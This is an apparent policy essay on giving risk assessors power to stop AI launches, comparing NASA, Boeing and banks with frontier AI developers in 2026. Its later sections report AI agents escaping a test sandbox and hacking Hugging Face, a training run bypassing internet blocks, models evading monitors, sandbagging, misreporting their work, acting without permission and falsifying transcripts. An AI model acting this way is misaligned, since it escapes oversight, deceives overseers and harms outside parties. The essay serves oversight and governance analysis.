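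Under the current rules, a disagreement between a technical authority and a programme manager goes up two separate reporting chains, if necessary as far as the head of NASA. The manager can sometimes go ahead at their own risk in the meantime. When human life is at risk, the relevant technical authorities must agree that the remaining risk is acceptable, the manager must formally accept it, and the people exposed to it must consent.

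### The Starliner decision

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the International Space Station on its first flight with a crew. Several thrusters failed during the approach, and helium leaked from the propulsion system. Boeing maintained that the capsule could bring the astronauts home safely. NASA's engineers spent the summer testing thrusters on the ground but couldn't confidently predict how the capsule's thrusters would behave.

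On 24 August, NASA's managers and technical authorities all supported bringing Starliner back empty. The capsule landed safely two weeks later, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. The safe landing doesn't show that NASA was wrong, because a capsule with a 1 in 50 chance of killing its crew would still land safely 49 times out of 50.

Unlike the Thiokol engineers, the people with doubts in 2024 had their own route to the top of the agency and their own funding, and NASA needed their agreement. They also worked for the customer, so Boeing couldn't overrule them. But NASA could bring the crew home another way, so it gave up much less by being cautious. The case is weaker evidence of what the technical authorities would do if refusing meant cancelling a programme.

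The same system had also approved the launch, although thrusters had failed on Starliner's earlier test flights and engineers hadn't fully explained why. NASA published its own investigation in February 2026, placing the flight in its most serious mishap category and criticising decision-making at both Boeing and NASA.

### Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of an American airliner before airlines can fly it with passengers. It has never had enough specialists to check everything, so it lets some employees of aircraft makers approve parts of the design on its behalf. Fatal airline crashes in the United States became extremely rare over the decades in which the FAA relied on these employees, so company employees can evidently do much of this work well.

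Before 2009, the FAA appointed these employees individually at Boeing and dealt with them directly. It then let Boeing choose them, much as the factories in Gujarat chose their auditors, and manage them in a new unit. The unit had about 1,500 Boeing employees, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw it.

The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down automatically based on a single sensor. During development, Boeing made the software considerably more powerful. FAA staff didn't fully understand the change, and the agency left Boeing's unit to approve the safety assessment that covered it. False sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

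The US House transportation committee's investigation, published in September 2020, found that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

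The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, in which 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The employees had expert knowledge, access to the design and a regulator's legal authority, but Boeing controlled their pay, promotion and workload, and it is hard to withhold approval from a manager who reviews one's performance.

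The FAA had its own failures, although it was legally independent of Boeing and could ground any aircraft. Its specialists complained that their managers had sided with Boeing against them on other safety questions. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix the software. It let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash happened less than five months after the first.

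The FAA was firmer after that crash, though it grounded the plane only after most other countries had. In December 2019, its head told Boeing's chief executive that the company's timetable for returning the MAX to service was unrealistic. The grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing billions of dollars. The FAA had the same power to ground the plane in 2018, but by 2019 the danger was public and the agency's own reputation was at stake.

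Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve each employee who acts on its behalf, and each has an adviser at the agency. Managers who interfere with those employees' work face fines. The FAA also has to review new safety-critical features itself before it can delegate their approval, and manufacturers have to disclose important information about systems like MCAS.

The reforms strengthened the employees' link to the regulator. An expert panel required by the same law reported on Boeing in February 2024. It found that the company had reorganised the unit in ways that gave managers fewer chances to interfere or retaliate, but that managers could still influence employees' salaries and decide who would go first in a temporary layoff.

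### How frontier AI differs

Assessors in these industries had several advantages that assessors of AI models mostly lack.

| Field | Evidence on how often things fail | Outside regulator | How quickly the product changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large banks | Decades of prices and defaults, but few major crises | Supervisors can fine banks and restrict their business | Trades change daily; measures of risk last for years |
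| Space Shuttle | 24 successful flights before Challenger | None; NASA approved its own launches | One basic design for 30 years |
| Airliners | Millions of flights a year | FAA must approve the design | Designs stay in service for decades |
| Frontier AI | Many minor incidents, no catastrophe from which to estimate a rate | No US agency has to approve a release | New models every few months |

Credit Suisse's risk staff could show a figure 25 times higher than the limit, and their superiors still did little. An AI assessor usually has less definite evidence, such as a near miss in a test or a survey with ambiguous answers. In Landier and colleagues' model, weaker evidence makes even a well-paid, independent risk manager less effective. An AI developer would therefore benefit less than a bank from having such a manager, unless it also required product teams to show that a model was safe.

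The Shuttle is the closest match, because NASA had little experience of failure and no outside regulator. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Rogers Commission, reported that NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at around 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. The engineers, who were closest to the hardware, gave a far better estimate even with few flights to go on. This supports Shah's view that assessors need to be close to the work, but it also shows that their knowledge helps little if managers can set it aside.

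The 737 MAX shows the risk of a product changing while it is being assessed. Boeing's engineers strengthened one piece of software, and the regulator's understanding of it fell behind even though development lasted years. AI developers may retrain a model or change its safeguards in the last weeks before a launch. An assessor's approval would therefore need to apply to one exact version, and any significant change would require another review.

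AI developers have some advantages over NASA. They can run a test thousands of times on the model they intend to release, whereas NASA couldn't rehearse a launch with the same boosters. They can also offer a model to a small group of customers first and withdraw it if something goes wrong. A limited release should catch problems that appear quickly in ordinary use, but it would help much less with a model that behaves well until it has access to something valuable, or with dangers that arise while only the developer is using the model.

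## Whether a power to stop launches would be used and would last

Developers made several limited releases of this kind in 2026. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April, and Google limited Gemini 4 Argon in October. In September, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra to businesses first so they could fix weaknesses in their own systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the launch of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

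With most of these steps, the company gave up less than it would have if a launch had been refused. A company that restricts a release can still charge the customers it chooses and use the model internally, and a training delay affects a model that doesn't exist yet. GPT-6.1 Astra is the only one of these cases in which a company gave up the planned launch of a model it had already built.

### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

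OpenAI planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the launch, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which The Wall Street Journal didn't identify. In some tests it inaccurately described what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes continued a project without asking permission and relied on outside tools when that was unsafe.

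The model had improved in one respect, giving up less easily on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within limits. For example, a lazy model stops working when it needs a password it doesn't have, while an overeager one may look for somebody else's.

Jain's reasons concern the model's behaviour, whereas the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concern a model's capabilities. OpenAI therefore seems to have used its own judgement to stop the launch when no threshold required it to. This counts in favour of integrated teams, because a risk officer who could veto a launch only when it crossed a published threshold might have had no grounds to object.

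Jain explained the decision publicly, but the available record doesn't show who made it. The safety team may have persuaded management, which would be evidence for integration, or the SSC may have insisted, which would be evidence for a veto held above management. Management may also have acted first. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for a "seemingly unilateral" decision but argues that no private company should be the one to make it.

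OpenAI was also under heavy pressure. On 20 September, a research model in training had bypassed the block on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. CBS News reported that President Trump and the Speaker of the House planned to meet executives of the leading AI companies the next day. Launching a model that OpenAI's own tests had found deceptive would have been embarrassing and perhaps legally dangerous.

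The cancellation came at a bad time for OpenAI, a day before its developer conference and the day Anthropic released a new model. But OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and had added two more GPT-6 models the week before. It also kept the underlying model for further training. So the case is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a refusal left it with nothing new to sell.

### Launches that nobody stopped

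These cases show that a company can hold back a model even if its assessors work for the managers who want to sell it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI did the same with internal use. Staff tried out a model trained for long tasks, found kinds of failure that the earlier tests had missed, and paused access to it.

The cases are much weaker evidence of how often companies refuse to launch a model when they should. Suppose a company tests 20 models in a year and should block the launch of five. If it blocks one and announces the decision, the public sees what it would have seen if only that one had been dangerous.

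A stricter assessor might have stopped the launch of GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI found that the model might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some training and testing until it had improved security. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this perhaps the first public case of a developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Less than a month later, OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached the threshold and began releasing it, with paying ChatGPT customers due to get access within days.

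In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI also disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks.

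OpenAI justified the launch by arguing that GPT-6 Astra was better behaved overall than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as with Sol. However, Mint reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations of the software supply chain. A reasonable assessor could have supported or opposed the launch on this evidence, and outsiders don't know whether anyone at OpenAI objected.

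One bad decision did become public, though it was about a test, not a launch. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's hacking evaluations, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the hacking tests three days later. The agents then broke into Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, describes these events and notes that OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face announced the attack. Had the agents broken into a less watchful company, the public might never have learned of the decision to continue.

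### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. In June 2024, The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that small tests had included results from an early version and that the board hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand.

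Rosie Campbell, another former OpenAI employee, discussed the board in court in 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that she said the model itself hadn't posed a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents" as the technology became more powerful. She also accepted that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

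A second dispute at the trial concerned GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one, according to Piedmont Exedra. Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified that Altman had been dishonest about that launch, according to a news report reposted by Sarkari Forms. The jury didn't have to decide whether this was true because it found that Musk had missed the deadline for suing, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

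A review board can't block a launch that it doesn't hear about in time. If the accounts are right, review of both launches depended on somebody deciding to consult the board, and nothing happened automatically when nobody did. A company could make this step harder to skip by building it into its software, for example by keeping a new model unavailable to customers until the head of risk enters a digital key.

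### The failed removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive, a stronger power than any risk officer would have. They used it on 17 November 2023, and told the public only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any staff who wanted to follow. Soon 95% of employees had signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Altman returned as chief executive within a week of his dismissal.

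Employees had several reasons to sign. Campbell testified that she had thought Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. Many employees also owned shares, and investors were preparing to buy some of those shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. That sale would probably not have gone ahead if the company had collapsed.

Vetoing one launch threatens employees much less than dismissing their chief executive. If a model comes out six weeks late, they keep their jobs and most of the value of their shares. OpenAI's 2023 crisis is therefore stronger evidence against relying on the power to dismiss a chief executive than against a launch veto. But a risk officer who repeatedly blocked a company's main product could eventually provoke a similar staff revolt. Staff would find it easier to accept a veto if they could read the reasons for it, whereas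 OpenAI's directors barely explained the dismissal.

The people who wanted more caution mostly lost influence afterwards. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after an investigation concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". That May, OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said it had been struggling to get enough. Of the directors who dismissed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo is still on the board, according to Inside Philanthropy.

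### The powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The SSC's power to stop a launch no longer depends only on OpenAI's own rules. When OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for not opposing the change. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the SSC can order protective measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's risk thresholds would permit the release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power.

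The California memorandum also required a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. That right goes further than the Preparedness Framework, under which management can launch without waiting for the committee. OpenAI wrote the framework six months before the agreements and, according to Not For Private Gain, hadn't updated it to reflect them by September 2026. The contract isn't public, so outsiders don't know whether every launch needs the committee's consent or which decisions count as safety and security matters.

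Other terms make the power hard to remove quietly. OpenAI has to notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority. A San Francisco court would hear any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement alone. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. A chief executive who wanted to weaken the committee would therefore have to worry about two elected officials as well as the board. But those officials might not want to fight a large employer, and the public probably couldn't enforce the agreement without them.

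The committee has used its authority at least twice. In November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, as O'Brien (2025) reports in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*. In May 2026, he testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) report from the courtroom. He added that its requests for more information had often delayed other models, and that it had met no pushback.

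This testimony is the best public evidence that a body above management at a frontier developer has delayed a launch. But Kolter didn't say which models were delayed, for how long, or how many releases the committee had reviewed. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee's authority, or that the committee had only asked for delays that management didn't mind.

Kolter also testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have any staff of their own. The committee could probably get some, because the memorandum requires OpenAI Group to provide the non-profit with the people and resources it reasonably needs, without charge, and the non-profit's board makes the final decision on what those are. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, seems to see the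 non-profit's role more narrowly. He testified that OpenAI Group is the part that "ensures safety" and called the non-profit a "grantmaking organization".

It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee about the agents' earlier misbehaviour before the attack on Hugging Face. With even two or three investigators of its own, the committee could have looked through incident records without waiting for management to report them.

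The non-profit that appoints the committee also has a financial interest in OpenAI's success. It received 26% of OpenAI Group in the reorganisation, a stake worth roughly $190 billion by September 2026. If a delayed launch lowered the company's value by 1%, the non-profit would lose about $1.9 billion that it could have spent on grants. The committee's members wouldn't personally lose that money, but they might hesitate to cause the loss.

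OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will remain in force after the sale.

### Who sits on the committee

OpenAI's *Our structure* names Kolter as the committee's chair but doesn't list the other members. Other sources point to a committee of five: Kolter, Christiano, D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. The evidence for Seligman is the weakest, since it comes from an entry in Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*. Her membership would fit O'Brien's count of four members in November 2025, before Christiano joined.

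If all five committee members still serve, three also sit on OpenAI Group's board and so have duties to the business they review. D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major OpenAI customer. Someone designing the committee from scratch would probably avoid these ties, though they don't show that any of the three would approve a dangerous model.

Christiano's arrival in September 2026 may make refusals more likely. He wrote at the time that he didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*). Having said this publicly, he would find it awkward to approve a launch on weak evidence. But he has only one of five votes, and OpenAI hasn't published the committee's voting rules.

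### Three dismissed researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, the safety researchers who had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation. The three published an open letter to the board, the SSC, the SAG and another advisory council, and OpenAI replied the next day.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. Nobody told him which statements were at issue or when he had made them. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, a problem the company itself had disclosed in GPT-6 Astra.

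Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he was suspected of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. According to the letter, he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Financial Express reports that Wang was given a different reason for her dismissal: OpenAI told her it was for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that she told the executive immediately after opening a sensitive message by mistake.

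OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It described a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and said the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, but gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

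Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to investigate, because the press had learned about designs that make its latest models harder to monitor, though the researchers deny being the source. Wang confirms that she had seen something she shouldn't have, but if her account is accurate, dismissal was harsh. The letter also describes internal policies that were still developing during the investigation, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that they were clear.

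The dismissals may discourage other assessors whichever side is right. If the three researchers are right, OpenAI punished them for doing their jobs. Even if OpenAI is right, the researchers' former colleagues don't know exactly what the three did wrong, so a cautious employee may stop speaking frankly to METR.

Suppose an assessor would forfeit $4 million in shares if dismissed, and thinks a blunt email to an outside evaluator carries a 3% risk of dismissal. The expected cost of sending the email is $120,000. In the earlier example with the same shareholding, a warning that lowered the company's value by 1% cost the assessor only $40,000. Fear of dismissal can therefore distort an assessment more than concern about the share price does. Paying the assessor in cash wouldn't remove that fear, because they would still have a salary to lose.

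A company needs to be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, but it could allow only a board committee to dismiss any risk assessor, the same protection proposed for the head of the risk function. The committee could then tell the remaining staff whether it had found any sign of retaliation, without revealing private details.

### Whistleblower protection

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53, if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

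The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee monthly on its response and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

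The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers, and colleagues with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't protect reports to outside evaluators such as METR. If Korbak's account is correct, his warnings to managers might be protected, provided they described a serious enough danger, but his conversations with METR probably wouldn't be. Lawmakers could close this gap by extending protection to reports made to evaluators the developer has invited in, with rules to safeguard trade secrets.

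Anthropic's own policy against retaliation covers reports that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic says its February 2026 update, published in March, added more ways to report and let staff ask informally whether something might be a breach. Asking informally could help an employee who isn't sure that a problem is serious enough for a formal complaint. But someone who thinks a launch follows the Responsible Scaling Policy and is still too dangerous may have no breach to report. Unlike SB 53, the retaliation policy is also something Anthropic can rewrite.

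Former employees need protection too. Kokotajlo said he gave up his OpenAI shares so that he could criticise the company after leaving. OpenAI later dropped the exit terms that had put departing employees in this position.

Whistleblower protection can't replace a veto, because it only lets employees raise concerns without losing their jobs. A manager can record a concern and launch the model the next day without breaking whistleblower rules.

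### A public register of refusals and overrides

A public register could show whether companies use the power to stop launches. It would have to list every release the assessors reviewed, including those they approved, because two delays in five reviews mean something very different from two in fifty. Each entry could give the assessors' recommendation, the final decision, the person or body that made it, and any conditions. For example, the entry for GPT-6.1 Astra would list the two failed evaluations and record whether the SAG and the SSC had wanted to stop the launch before management did.

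Companies could publish entries six months late and leave out details that would help an attacker. OpenAI could include its entries in the public report on its mission that its agreement with California requires at least once a year. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to use the first report, due around late October 2026, to disclose when and how the SSC delayed releases. California's attorney general could inspect the full register in private, since OpenAI Group's senior staff must already be available to meet with that office every quarter.

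A register alone wouldn't reveal the launches that companies should have stopped. The proposed outside reviewers could help find them by checking a sample of the independent risk function's decisions each year. The existing arrangements would look fairly good if the reviewers would have refused one approval in fifty, but if they would have refused one in five, public refusals such as that of GPT-6.1 Astra would be a poor guide to how the company usually behaves.

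To learn whether the power lasts, outsiders would have to follow what happens after an expensive refusal. The register could record whether the person who refused still held the job a year later, and whether the risk function's budget and authority had shrunk. A refusal that delayed a company's main product just before its stock market listing would be a much harder test than any developer is publicly known to have faced.

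## Where separation works poorly in frontier AI

Even a risk function that survived such a test could stop only the decisions submitted to it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while running mostly on a model that nobody planned to release, so there was no launch decision for a risk function to veto.

### Danger before launch

The Hugging Face breach began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped an isolated test environment. The model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that only a few employees used. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also found that their models had hacked real systems during tests before release. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*,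 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers.

The hacking test was part of OpenAI's own risk assessment. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do at full strength. This improves the measurement, but it also means an assessor who demands more tests before agreeing to a launch creates more chances for an accident. Someone other than the assessors should therefore check that each test is safe to run.

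METR had looked for this kind of danger a few months earlier, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and told it how staff used and monitored these models. METR assessed whether the agents inside each company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it very hard to shut down. It expected a rogue deployment that was very hard to shut down to become substantially more plausible within months.

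The agents misbehaved mostly to finish their tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to succeed or appear to succeed. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no flagrant attempts to gain long-term power. The July attack fits this description, since the agents were trying to pass their hacking test.

METR assessed each company's use of AI over a month, regardless of what the company was releasing at the time. METR considers such regular assessments much more promising for detecting misaligned models than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release. They would also cover the unreleased models that, according to The Indian Express, have sped up Anthropic's research.

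Anthropic's policy covers internal use, and the RSO approves relevant decisions in advance, but much of the scrutiny comes afterwards. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. An attack could happen well within that period, since the decisive stage of the Hugging Face attack took less than 13 hours.

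OpenAI has tried to move its checks earlier. Under the procedure it described in November 2026, a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment, because it can't yet trust the model's behaviour. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. According to IT Home's summary of the procedure (2026), once employees start using a model, they can connect it to the wider internet, Slack and the company's code. OpenAI then depends more on the model's good behaviour and on monitoring.

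*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model works as an agent must also be linked to an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough. A central system called Control Room can cut off a job within 35 seconds of being told to.

The effectiveness of these gates depends on who controls them. Research managers may want a training run to continue as much as product managers want a launch. If research managers also approve the safety cases, OpenAI's added gates are not independent. The SAG may review decisions at each stage and the SSC may oversee them, but those decisions may not require either body's consent. The SSC can halt a release, but outsiders don't know whether its approval right covers the earlier stages. A better arrangement would require consent from the head of an independent risk function before a new kind of training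 run or the first internal use, and let the security staff on duty stop any job immediately.

### Assessors who need the builders' help

Moving the approval decision from launch to training makes assessors more dependent on the people they assess. A finished model is fairly easy to hand over for testing, but someone reviewing a training run needs the company's software, its records and an engineer to explain them.

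METR was unusually open about how its dependence on the companies affected its Frontier Risk Report. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could have withdrawn without the public finding out. This applied to all four companies. METR also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, partly to preserve good working relationships. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. METR stands by the report, and the companies had no right of approval over it. But readers can't tell how a less tactful assessor's report would have differed.

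The investigation at OpenAI shows the same dependence in more detail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine. They didn't review the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then invited them back twice and supplied far more material after they pointed out gaps in the records. It also gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The investigators needed this generosity to do their work. They also worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident.

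A separate review in July and August had tighter conditions. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitored its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers had to use company devices that never left the building. They couldn't independently reveal what OpenAI had redacted. They still found several new flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. Restricted access can therefore be useful, though the researchers hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes.

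The shortage of qualified people is harder to fix. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Barnes, who founded METR, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, so a rule against anyone who had ever worked for a developer would exclude her. It would make more sense to ban assessors from holding shares in developers or negotiating jobs with them, require a waiting period after leaving a developer, and spend public money on training assessors.

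A law could give accredited assessors a right to see raw records and speak privately with staff, so that developers could no longer end an awkward assessment by withdrawing their invitation. Developers and assessors could agree in advance on redaction rules to protect trade secrets. Assessors would still need engineers to explain unfamiliar systems, so they would have to check important explanations by repeating the tests themselves.

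### Builders who stop looking

Engineers may look less carefully for faults when finding them becomes somebody else's job. Suppose engineers working on their own catch 80% of serious faults. If independent assessors then catch half of the rest, 10% get through. But if the engineers catch only 60% because they are relying on the assessors, 20% get through, the same share as with no assessors at all.

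When an assessor controls the launch, engineers who want to launch may keep quiet about their doubts. Like the biased advisers in Crawford and Sobel's model, they have a reason to shade what they report. Separation may also make other staff less careful if they assume the assessor is watching for risks. This may have happened at the banks that bought more of the riskiest derivatives after appointing a chief risk officer.

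The evidence from AI developers is thinner. In late May 2026, one team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, responders found that agents had compromised part of the same system, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, according to the technical report. This shows that a warning can stay within one team, but not that anybody withheld it or expected an independent assessor to find the problem.

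The training run that bypassed its internet restrictions in September comes closer. A human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run continued for hours. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI said the run hadn't stopped automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. People seem to have taken the safeguard's failure to trigger as a sign that they didn't need to act. Control Room's 35 seconds start only when a person or system gives the order, so a faster switch doesn't remove that hesitation.

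The best remedy is to leave the burden of proof with the builders. They would write the safety case and sign a list of every doubt they knew of, and the assessors would then look for mistakes. The company should treat an honestly reported fault much more leniently than an omitted doubt. It could also record who first found each fault. If the builders' share fell after the risk function gained its veto, that would be an early sign that they were relying too much on the assessors.

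### More updates than anyone can review

Suppose a developer makes 40 changes a year to its released models and a thorough review takes one team four weeks. Reviewing every change would take 160 weeks of work a year, which would require four teams. A single team would have little more than a week for each change and would probably check only that the paperwork was complete.

Even a small update to an existing model can cause problems, as the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users did. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report for every release. A company could require full reviews only for new models and for changes that give a model new tools or wider access, and use automatic tests for the rest. But many small changes can add up. Suppose an update passes if it makes the model at most 0.5 percentage points more likely to answer dangerous requests than the previous version. Six updates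 that each add 0.4 points would all pass, for a total rise of 2.4 points. If the company instead compared each update with the last version that had a full review, the second update would trigger a new review because the total rise would be 0.8 points.

Assessors could also review a sample of the small updates in depth and regularly assess the whole company for problems that no single update reveals. The sample should be random so that builders can't predict which updates will get closer review.

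A strict veto can do harm when a dangerous model is already on sale. If the assessors' silence counts as refusal, a company that finds a hole in its biological safeguards might have to wait for consent before repairing it. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering update within days, and making the company wait four weeks would have been foolish. Builders should be free to withdraw a model or tighten its safeguards at once and tell the assessors afterwards. The assessors would need to check these changes too, because builders might call an ordinary update a repair.

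### When AI does the analysis

Most of these repairs produce more records than people can read. The Hugging Face investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents. OpenAI's monitoring system passes suspicious activity to automated investigators, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for threats. Transformer reports that Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. An AI system may therefore write the software for a danger test, run the test and summarise the results for the people who sign the assessment.

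If two teams use the same AI system, they can make the same mistakes even if they have separate managers and budgets. Suppose an internal team and an outside evaluator each miss 10% of serious faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1% of those faults. But if both rely on the same model to read the logs, and the model causes most of the misses, both could miss close to 10%.

A model might also tamper with the evidence. In the July incident, agents tried to mislead the software they thought would check their work. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. The agents weren't trying to fool METR, but METR had to rely on the same transcripts.

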